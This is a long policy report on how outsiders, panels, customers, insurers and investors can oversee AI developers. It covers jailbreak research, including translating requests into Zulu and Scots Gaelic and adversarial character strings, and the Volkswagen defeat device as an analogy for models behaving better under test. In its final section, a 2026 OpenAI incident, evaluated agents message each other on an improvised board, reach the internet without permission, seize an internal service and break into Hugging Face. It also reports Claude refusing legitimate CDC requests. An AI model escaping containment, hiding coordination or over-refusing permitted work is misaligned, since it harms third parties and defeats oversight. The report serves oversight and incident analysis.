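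Outsiders also try things that a company's testers haven't thought of. In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 refused almost all of the requests in English, but 79% succeeded in at least one of several such languages. Testers working only in English would probably have missed this. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many other faults that outsiders found after a model's release.

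### The Volkswagen case

The Volkswagen emissions scandal shows how an outside measurement can lead to enforcement. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, wanted to know whether diesel cars could be clean on real roads. Measurements in Europe had raised doubts, and ICCT hoped to use cars sold in the United States to show European lawmakers what was possible. It wasn't looking for fraud. The dates below come mainly from a timeline by CAFEE (2019), the West Virginia University laboratory that did the tests.

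1. In November 2012, ICCT invited laboratories to bid for the work. Arvind Thiruvengadam, one of the researchers who won it, recalls in MPR News' *How a little lab in West Virginia caught Volkswagen's big cheat* (2015) that they were happy to be the first to test diesel cars on the road.
2. Between March and May 2013, they tested three cars, two of them Volkswagens, in a laboratory and on the road. The Volkswagens passed in the laboratory. On the road, according to WVU Today (2015), one emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times.
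3. In May 2014, the university submitted its final report. ICCT informed the Californian and federal environmental regulators and alerted Volkswagen.
4. In December 2014, Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall, which it said would fix the problem.
5. In 2015, California's regulator tested repaired cars and found that they still polluted too much. The regulators then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation.
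6. On 3 September 2015, Volkswagen engineers admitted that the cars had a "defeat device", software that recognised an official test and cut emissions while it lasted.

The federal regulator made the case public that month. The case covered about half a million cars in the United States, and Transport & Environment's *VW caught cheating emissions tests by US regulators after ICCT tip-off* gives a worldwide total of 11 million. Volkswagen's chief executive resigned within days.

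ICCT funded research into a question that the regulators had not asked, and the university had the equipment and no stake in the result. But neither could see the software or make Volkswagen explain itself, and without the regulators' threat to the 2016 models, the company might have kept offering technical excuses. The regulators had that power all along, but they approved the cars for years because they relied on a test that the software could recognise. Tests of AI models have the same weakness when the models behave better under evaluation.

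This success would be hard to repeat with AI. Almost 16 months passed between the university's report and the admission. At the pace of releases that Gomez and colleagues cite, an AI company could release four major models in that time. AI researchers also have less freedom to run tests, because most people who test a frontier model do so through an account that the developer can close, whereas anyone can rent a Volkswagen and drive it where they like.

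### Seven chatbots and an election

Outsiders can still learn a lot by testing public products. Before the American elections of November 2026, a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a consultancy to put voters' questions to seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. The researchers took the wording from Google's autocomplete suggestions so that the questions would resemble what people type. Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, cover 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

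In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have caused somebody to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. One in three of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. For four questions that the researchers also asked in Spanish, the services gave no usable answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% in English.

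McQue (2026) covered the study for the American broadcaster NPR the day before the election, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' replies. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. OpenAI objected to a separate experiment by NPR, in which reporters got ChatGPT and other chatbots to list candidates, often by saying that the user was in a hurry. Anthropic said IFPG had done part of its research through an API, the connection that software developers use, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG answered that an internal comparison had found Claude's answers through the API and the website to be similar.

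Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle. *Testing the Black Box* (2026), a paper on health chatbots, explains that a test through an API can miss the effects of a user's history and of safety measures built into the website. But it also describes how companies obstruct large tests of the website itself through terms of service, limits on requests and bot detection. Researchers therefore have to choose between testing through the API, which lets the company dismiss their results, and testing the website, which the company may forbid.

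A small test could settle this dispute in an afternoon. Someone could type 100 of the voting questions into Claude's website by hand. They would probably find 5 to 16 wrong answers if the true error rate there were one in ten, and 24 to 43 if it were one in three. These ranges don't overlap, so the test would show whether the website was much better.

Researchers who are independent of AI companies can still be biased about other things. IFPG's questions about political attacks covered only attacks on Democratic candidates, so a Republican might reasonably distrust its choice of questions on that topic. Answers about registration deadlines are easier to check. In *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, Nix (2026) reported on another study in September, which found that nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers were incomplete or outdated. That figure is higher than IFPG's partly because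 it counts incomplete answers, but both studies found that mistakes were common.

Only the companies know how many people such mistakes could reach. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) estimates that 0.51% of American conversations with Claude on its consumer app were about elections or voting, and that only 0.01% asked for advice on whom or what to vote for. Wrong deadlines may therefore have mattered more than the candidate lists.

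### What stands in researchers' way

AI companies' terms of service often forbid jailbreaking and other methods that find the most serious faults. When Longpre and colleagues reviewed seven developers in early 2024, they knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator could reproduce copyrighted pictures. The company also warned users in its terms that if their deliberate infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

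Much of this evidence comes from informal conversations among researchers who want the rules to change, so it doesn't show how common suspensions are. But even if bans are rare, one can do a researcher serious harm, because they may need the same account for all their other work. Longpre and colleagues say that some researchers therefore choose safer subjects, such as the text a model produces instead of its more offensive images.

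The law adds to the uncertainty. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation, and copyright law restricts bypassing technical locks. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. The Justice Department said in 2022 that it wouldn't prosecute good-faith security research, but this policy doesn't stop companies from suing. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen, a lawyer at the security company HackerOne, points out that the policy also may not cover all AI research.

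Cost also limits what independent researchers can study. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the cost of developing a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if this continues. Most tests don't require training a model. But a university that wanted to study what happens when training penalises a model's written reasoning, as Google's accidentally did, would have to use a much smaller model, and the result might not apply to larger ones.

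Even researchers with an account and enough money can't test a company's internal models, and the company may change or withdraw a public one before anybody can repeat their work. Safeguards can also shut out the people best able to check them. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) notes that filters against weapons research block some legitimate scientists, and that unfiltered access remains limited to large corporations. A biologist who tests whether a model could help build a weapon may see that the filter works without learning what the model could do unfiltered.

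### Safe harbours and shared flaw reports

Longpre and colleagues want companies to make two promises to researchers who follow agreed rules on testing and disclosure. A legal safe harbour would protect the researchers from lawsuits, and a technical safe harbour would protect their accounts. The company would not be the only judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith, as it could be under Meta's and Anthropic's policies at the time.

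Criminals might claim to be researchers, and the proposal offers two ways to deal with this. Universities or nonprofits could vouch for people in advance, or companies could keep suspending suspicious accounts but give researchers a transparent way to appeal. Vouching works better for a professor than for someone like the Midjourney artist, who has no institution behind them. Anyone can appeal, but a researcher might wait weeks for a decision while the faulty system stays in use, so companies could reasonably offer both options.

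Developers have adopted parts of this proposal. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard commitment for companies. Those that adopt it promise not to sue good-faith AI researchers, to exempt them from some terms of service and to support them if somebody else sues. The commitment is voluntary and covers only systems the company owns or controls. CyberScoop found that OpenAI and Anthropic generally keep tighter control over outside testing. OpenAI, for instance, chooses the members of its tester network, some of whom may work as little as five to ten hours a year.

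Companies also pay outside researchers to report flaws. OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded reports of 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That month, OpenAI (2026) added a bounty for safety problems, such as hidden text on a website that hijacks a user's AI agent. To qualify, such an attack must work at least half the time. The programme excludes ordinary jailbreaks. Researchers who want to look for biological dangers must apply to a private programme and, if accepted, sign a confidentiality agreement. Secrecy makes sense for instructions that could be used to kill people, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether anyone else learns that its safeguards failed.

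Smaller companies are further behind. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 64% had some channel for reporting security problems, but only 18% explicitly recognised problems specific to AI.

A researcher who has permission to test a model must still work out whom to tell about any flaws. In 2023, a team led from Carnegie Mellon University found strings of odd characters that got past the safeguards of several companies' models at once. Each company needed the warning, but developers seldom pass such reports to competitors. In 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by many of the people behind the safe harbour proposal, called for standard reports, broader disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a shared system for sending each report to everyone affected.

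In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have now built a version of that system. They first compared 12 existing reporting channels. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from 7 to 53 questions. Their own form has six required answers. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Because possessing such material can be a crime even for a researcher, the form directs those reports to the proper authorities. For anything else, the researcher chooses recipients from dozens of developers, databases and security agencies, and the system sends the report to all those selected.

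OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped design FLARE-AI, and several organisations have committed to connecting their own systems to it. By default, it doesn't keep copies of reports, so attackers have less to steal. But it doesn't file reports with regulators, and companies can still ignore reports made through it. Nobody has yet measured whether it gets faults fixed sooner.

### Scientific panels

Ministers can't read thousands of technical papers, so governments have asked panels of scientists to do it for them. These include the panel behind the International AI Safety Report, the UN's scientific panel, and the European Union's panel of independent experts under its AI Act.

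| Body | Origin and members | Task | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads more than 100 experts | Summarises evidence on general-purpose AI without recommending policies | None |
| EU scientific panel | The AI Act provides for it. Up to 60 experts, independent of AI developers | Advises the EU's AI Office and helps it to evaluate models | Can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, and ask the European Commission to demand information from its developer |
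| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | The General Assembly created it in August 2025. 40 experts serve in a personal capacity for three years | Publishes a yearly summary for all member states, without prescribing policies. Military uses are outside its mandate | None |

The EU panel comes closest to the arrangement that worked against Volkswagen, because it connects researchers with a body that has legal power. The Commission still decides whether to demand the information or act on an alert. But a formal warning from experts about a particular model will make it harder for officials to say later that nobody told them.

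The other two panels influence governments mainly by establishing which facts are well supported. This is useful when a company and its critics describe the same evidence differently. Many governments may also find it easier to accept a report that doesn't tell them what to do. Even so, the United States, where most frontier developers are based, voted against appointing the UN panel's members.

Yearly reports are slow for this subject. The International AI Safety Report has published shorter updates between editions since October 2025, and the UN panel discussed the OpenAI incident within months. A harder problem is that the panels mostly depend on what companies and researchers have already published. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers send independent experts their safety test results and reports of accidents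 and near misses, while only governments receive the details of training runs. The experts would then advise both governments and developers. They would need good security, and governments should choose experts in subjects where government staff are weak.

Kolt worked on the proposal at Google DeepMind, which also employed two of the other contributors. Research on overseeing AI companies typically depends this closely on those companies. These ties don't make the proposal wrong, and people inside a developer may know best what it could report.

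### Dependence on industry

Industry has most of the money and computers. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) found in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* that companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. In 2021, American government agencies outside defence spent about $1.5 billion on AI, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion. These figures cover more than research, since most of the corporate money went into products, but a gap of more than two hundred to one leaves universities little chance of keeping up.

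Companies also hire most new AI PhDs. According to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2024*, the share of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who went into industry rose from 41% in 2011 to 71% in 2022, while the share who stayed in universities fell from 42% to 20%. This supplies developers' safety teams with trained staff. But a student who hopes to work at one of a few companies has a reason not to embarrass any of them, and every professor who leaves makes it harder to train future auditors and regulators.

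Professors who stay in academia may still depend on company money. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) studied computer science departments at four leading North American universities. More than half of the AI professors whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. Access can also depend on personal connections. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into the company's access programmes, while outsiders sometimes never heard back.

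None of these figures shows that the research is biased. Medicine offers better evidence on that point. A 2017 Cochrane review found that drug and device studies with industry sponsors were 27% more likely to report favourable results than those without. AI safety may be different, since companies sometimes fund people who publish alarming findings about their models. But the money can also affect which questions researchers ask, and a review of published results can't include a study that nobody proposed. Evaluators under contract to a developer have an even more direct reason for caution.

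Public funding could reduce this dependence, although it is hard to keep companies out entirely. The US government's National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024, gives academics computing time, part of it donated by companies including Nvidia and Microsoft. A five-year grant that doesn't require a company's approval would let a researcher publish an unwelcome result without losing funding for the next study. Governments could also require any developer that sells AI to the state to let researchers with such grants test the same product through the interface the public uses.

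## What customers, insurers and investors can demand

Any large customer can oversee a developer by attaching conditions to what it buys. The customer writes a requirement into the contract, such as an outside test of every new model, and the developer supplies evidence that it has complied. The customer keeps a right to inspect in case the evidence looks doubtful. It must also be willing to refuse the purchase if the evidence never arrives, because otherwise it is only requesting information.

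Insurers can make similar demands before offering cover, and investors before providing funding. None of them needs a new law to do this, so they could move faster than a regulator if they wanted to.

### What security certification achieved

Business customers have demanded security audits from software suppliers for more than a decade. Before a bank lets another company store its records, it usually asks for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines the supplier's security controls, or a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Many young software companies get their first audit because a large customer won't sign without one. Smaller customers then benefit from the audit too, though they couldn't have forced the company to get it.

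Customers that require security certificates have made some dull but important habits normal, such as closing the accounts of employees who leave. It is harder to tell how many break-ins these requirements have prevented. The British government, which has required its Cyber Essentials certificate for some public contracts since 2014, says that organisations with the controls it covers make 92% fewer insurance claims. But organisations that get certified were probably more careful to begin with.

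A certificate also covers less than buyers tend to assume, because the supplier decides which systems are in scope and writes many of the controls. In 2023, attackers got into the customer support system of Okta, which manages logins for thousands of businesses and had a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate. Customers noticed the breach before Okta did. One of them, BeyondTrust, alerted Okta on 2 October, and Okta confirmed the breach more than two weeks later.

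AI has a similar standard, ISO 42001, and Anthropic obtained a certificate under it in January 2025. The standard covers how a company manages AI risks, which is useful to a hospital choosing a supplier, but a certificate doesn't show whether the company's latest model could help somebody build a weapon. A buyer who wants to know that needs an audit of the developer.

### Businesses, governments and individual users

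A large business can negotiate with the developer, and might ask for notice before a model changes, a report of any serious incident within three days, and permission to run its own tests. It may also find faults that matter to everyone. Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and resells its models, seems to have reported the jailbreak that led to the export controls of June 2026. But most business buyers ask mainly about what could hurt them, such as leaked data and wrong answers.

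Governments can be more demanding customers. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US Defense Department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top-secret clearance. Before each new Claude model goes into operational use, the department and its cloud suppliers test it with prompts that resemble real work. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise those tests.

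Brundage and colleagues want governments to make audits a condition of public contracts for frontier AI, with the toughest requirements in areas such as health and defence. Governments can also set conditions that don't concern safety. An executive order of July 2025, for example, required American agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

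Individual users have to accept the developer's terms or go without. They can't inspect anything, and one cancelled subscription makes no difference. *Trust or Check?* (2026), a game-theory paper that treats trust as checking less often, argues that checking has to be easy for users, because otherwise companies can shift more and more risk onto them.

### Why buyers do little about catastrophic risk

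Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the contract between an AI company and its customer. Suppose a safeguard costs a business customer $50,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance that its AI agents cause a $10 billion disaster by one in 100,000. The safeguard is worth having because it prevents $100,000 of expected harm a year. But if the customer would go bankrupt after paying $20 million, the safeguard reduces its own expected losses by only $200 a year.

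Buyers also can't see the quality they would be paying for. If an AI agent does something dangerous once in a million tasks, a customer that gives it 100,000 tasks a year has less than a one in ten chance of seeing this in any given year. That customer can't tell careful suppliers from careless ones, and the careless ones can charge less.

A customer that discovers a problem may stay because switching providers is expensive. When President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude in February 2026, the Defense Department got six months to phase it out. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the department hadn't yet finished.

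Some customers would prefer weaker safeguards. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, which was sensible because its experts have good reasons to ask about diseases. But a developer that wants to keep a limit may have to turn a customer away, and a competitor may take the business.

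### The Defense Department and Anthropic

The Defense Department had used Claude under rules already looser than those for ordinary customers. In the autumn of 2025, it told Anthropic to remove the remaining restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all of them except the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused. Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The department also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, a label meant for suppliers that could expose government systems to sabotage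 or spying.

The department argues that elected leaders and military commanders should decide how the armed forces fight, within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, says Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. That requirement would be hard to accept during an attack. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but shouldn't keep control over lawful military uses of technology that a mission depends on.

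Anthropic argues that it knows how its models fail. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Department of War that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. The company didn't refuse military work in general. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) points out that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

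The two limits were weaker than the fight over them suggests, because they existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't see how the department used Claude, so it might never have learned of a breach.

The courts have disagreed. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the department could choose any supplier, but had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising the government. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that the third judge, Karen LeCraft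 Henderson, called the department's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

Lin found that Anthropic can't alter or switch off a model once the department has installed it. The majority's concern still makes some sense, because a model can refuse a request without anyone at Anthropic changing it, as the public health agency discovered. The department's own tests should catch many of these refusals, but they can't cover every situation in a war.

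On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree.

If the department had bought from a competitor, Anthropic would have lost one customer. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars, which is more than its early statements suggested. In March, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation left the vast majority of customers unaffected. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other vendors never raised such concerns, and the designation gives those vendors another reason not to raise them. A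 democratic government has a better claim than a company to decide what its army may do, but a supplier that considers its product unfit for some purpose should be able to say so without losing unrelated customers.

### Users who trust only good regulators

An individual user can't pressure a developer the way a defence ministry can, but large numbers of users might push regulators to do their job properly. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues study this in *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) using evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy others who are doing better.

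In each round, a user decides whether to trust and adopt an AI system, a developer decides whether to follow the safety rules, and a regulator decides whether to enforce them. Following and enforcing the rules both cost extra. The regulator gets its funding only if people adopt AI, as it would if a levy on AI sales paid for it. The table shows what each player earns when the user adopts the system. The figures come from one of the paper's simulations, except for the user's loss of 2 from unsafe AI, which is illustrative.

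| Developer | Regulator | User earns | Developer earns | Regulator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rules | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Follows the rules | Doesn't enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Breaks the rules | Enforces | −2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Breaks the rules | Doesn't enforce | −2 | 4 | 4 |

Whatever the developer does, the regulator does better by not enforcing the rules. Without enforcement, the developer does better by breaking them. Users then lose by adopting AI, so they stop using it, and no one gains anything. Raising the fine doesn't help, because the regulator never imposes it. If unsafe AI were still slightly useful to users, they would adopt it anyway, and the developer would keep breaking the rules.

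If governments reward regulators for catching unsafe developers, enforcement can rise and fall in a cycle. When regulators enforce the rules, developers start to comply, and soon nobody is left to catch. Regulators then stop enforcing, and developers go back to breaking the rules. Bova's bounties for auditors fail for much the same reason.

The alternative is for users to look at the regulator's record and adopt AI only if the regulator enforces. A regulator that does nothing now earns 0 instead of 4, because nobody adopts AI under its supervision. Let x be the share of users who trust in this conditional way, while the rest stay away from AI. If developers are complying, enforcement pays when:

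x × regulator's funding > cost of enforcement

With funding of 4 and a cost of 0.5, x must exceed one in eight. Developers need a reason to comply too. If z is the share of regulators that enforce, complying pays when:

x × z × penalty > cost of complying

Here the penalty is 1.5 and the cost of complying is 0.5, so x times z must exceed one third. In the simulations with cheap enforcement, discerning users can bring about safe development, proper enforcement and full trust. They can't do this if enforcement costs 5, which is more than the regulator's entire funding. If unsafe AI would still have been useful, discerning users may even be worse off than trusting users, because they go without it.

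The result depends on users being able to tell a good regulator from a bad one. They can't do this for the American testing framework, because its details remain secret. The result also depends on nobody in the conditional version adopting AI without checking the regulator's record. If most people did, the regulator would get most of its funding whether it enforced or not. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, including that users can't choose between AI systems and that the model doesn't fully capture the race between companies.

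The assumption that matters most for catastrophic risk is that unsafe AI harms only the person who uses it. Someone choosing a chatbot has little reason to care whether the developer's internal model might break into another company's servers. Discerning users could therefore help make products reliable without preventing something like the OpenAI incident.

### Insurers

Insurers have a stronger reason than most users to examine AI closely, because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. Until recently, many policies covered harm from AI without mentioning it. For example, the law firm Fenwick explains that a cyber policy might pay for a data breach that involved an AI system.

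Insurers rely heavily on standard forms from Verisk, which introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* gives the definition used in the exclusions, which covers any system trained on data that can create content or responses. That includes practically every frontier model. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), the insurer Berkley has introduced its own exclusion, which it labels "absolute".

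It isn't clear how far these exclusions have spread. In July, Insurance Journal (2026) reported that more insurers were filing them, but that the extent of their use might not be known until policies came up for renewal. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes 2026) found that most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

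An insurance exclusion gives a developer no reason to improve, because it applies equally to careful and careless companies. A lower premium for careful companies would be more useful, but insurers have very little data on which to base one. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 similar companies for a year and none of them has an AI disaster. Each company's yearly chance of a disaster could still be anywhere from zero to about 0.3%. If a disaster would cost $1 billion, the fair premium could be anywhere from zero to about $3 million.

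AI losses may also happen all at once. An insurer can cover 1,000 houses in different towns because they won't all burn down on the same night. But 1,000 businesses that use the same model could all suffer from the same fault. If each pays a premium of $10,000 and loses $1 million, the insurer has collected $10 million and owes $1 billion.

Insurers can offer cover without much data if they require customers to take good precautions. After heavy losses from ransomware around 2020, many cyber insurers began to insist that customers use a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone. The AI Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched publicly in 2025, is trying something similar for AI agents by combining a safety standard, audits and insurance.

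However, insurers can't simply reuse their old conditions. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Hinton (2026) interviewed Erin Kenneally, who says that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally's company sells underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk, so she benefits if the old methods look inadequate. Still, a standard control such as a second login step would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from leaving their test environment.

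Brundage and colleagues want governments to quickly approve or reject insurers' outstanding requests about exclusions. They also want public contracts to require frontier developers to have explicit cover for AI risks. Two of the paper's contributors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which could gain business from such a requirement. The idea is still reasonable because an insurer would then have to examine each developer that wanted to sell to the government.

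Even a well-informed insurer has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $1 trillion if both exceed its policy limit. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. The month before, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times the $300 million figure, to settle a single copyright case.

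### Investors

Frontier developers need to raise enormous sums before they can earn them back, which should give investors a lot of influence. Rosenbacke and colleagues think investors have used it mostly to reward speed. The best-known case of investors intervening at a frontier developer fits this view. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft and other investors pressed for his return, and most of the staff threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

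Investors can demand more when a company sells shares to the public, as Anthropic is preparing to do. American law requires the company to describe its main risks in a prospectus, and buyers can sue if the prospectus misstates or omits something important. A developer that boasted of its safety testing while hiding a report that the tests didn't work could face a very expensive lawsuit. But the law is meant to protect people who buy the shares, not people the AI might harm. A company can also satisfy much of the requirement by listing many possible dangers with little information about how likely each one is.

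Shareholders of listed companies can also put proposals to a vote, such as a request for a report on AI risks. At Alphabet, which owns Google, and at Meta, the founders hold shares with extra votes. If founders with 51% of the votes oppose a proposal, it fails even if every other shareholder supports it. In that case, a proposal that gets 20% of all votes has won about 41% of the votes the founders don't control. In November 2025, the SEC said that for the season running to September 2026, it would stop ruling on most disputes over which proposals companies may leave off the ballot. That made it easier for companies to leave out proposals they disliked.

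Large pension funds have better incentives than most shareholders because they own a little of almost everything. Suppose a risky release would add $50 billion to a developer's value but has a 1% chance of wiping $10 trillion off the value of all other companies. Someone who owns only the developer's shares would want the release. A fund that owns 1% of every company would gain $500 million but have an expected loss of $1 billion, so it should vote against the release.

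Some investors have defended a developer's restrictions. Investor Advocates for Social Justice, the Nathan Cummings Foundation and others joined a brief supporting Anthropic against the Defense Department, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. These groups have much less money at stake than the companies that supply Anthropic's computing power.

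Investors and lenders could demand more in their contracts. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose contracts that give an outsider the power to stop a system, as a step between voluntary disclosure and law. For example, a lender might release the next $2 billion only after an independent evaluator confirms that the developer has fixed a particular fault. The lender would have to insist on this condition before signing, and a developer with several eager lenders could borrow from one that didn't require it.

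## How a warning travels from discovery to action

Audits, contracts and laws all depend on somebody passing bad news to a person who can act on it. A warning has to get through six steps:

1. Someone notices that something is wrong.
2. Someone understands what it means.
3. The right people hear about it.
4. Someone with authority decides what to do.
5. The system stops or changes.
6. Other developers learn from what happened.

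### The OpenAI incident, step by step

In the OpenAI incident of 2026, the first step happened in May and the fifth wasn't complete until the end of July. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission |
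| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue |
| 5 to 7 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it |
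| 19 and 20 July | After another alert, OpenAI began stopping the evaluation and found the link to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |
| 23 to 29 July | OpenAI shut down the internal models involved |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published their own |

OpenAI's staff or tools detected something wrong three times before the break-in, so detection wasn't the main problem. An outside body without access to the company's logs couldn't have noticed sooner, but an auditor could have asked beforehand which tests nobody was monitoring properly. OpenAI had monitors for its models' written reasoning but didn't run them on these evaluations. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

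Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't grasp its wider significance until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, who draw on the UN panel's September brief. Part of the difficulty was deciding what kind of problem it was. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue, and only later as the result of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. An outside specialist in how models misbehave could have shortened this delay, but only if they had standing access to the logs or a colleague at OpenAI had thought to share them.

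The May observation also didn't reach the leaders handling the July response, who didn't know about the message board or see why the agents' messages to each other mattered. An outside body could require the company to log such observations in one place, where responders would find them, though it can't easily relay them between the company's teams itself.

A different warning travelled quickly. On 6 July, the day after responders found the damage to the internal service, OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the service, about the flaw the agents had used. Software companies have a long-established practice of reporting security flaws to whoever can fix them, but staff who saw agents leaving notes for each other had no such routine.

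Hugging Face, the victim, also had trouble finding the right recipient for its warning. It reported the attack to the local police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. The companies compared evidence on 20 July. OpenAI had found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server. An incident centre that received reports from both companies might have made the connection a few days earlier. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but it might have helped OpenAI, whose own network the agents were still attacking on 19 July.

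Only OpenAI could decide to stop the evaluation on 27 June. An evaluator with the right to publish could not have stopped it that day, and even one with the right to stop it would have needed somebody on call. The decision to restart on 7 July was a better opportunity for an outsider to intervene, because the evaluations were already off and a few more days' delay would have done fairly little harm. Before agreeing to the restart, a reviewer might have asked what the agents had been doing. But the reviewer might also have approved it, since OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about.

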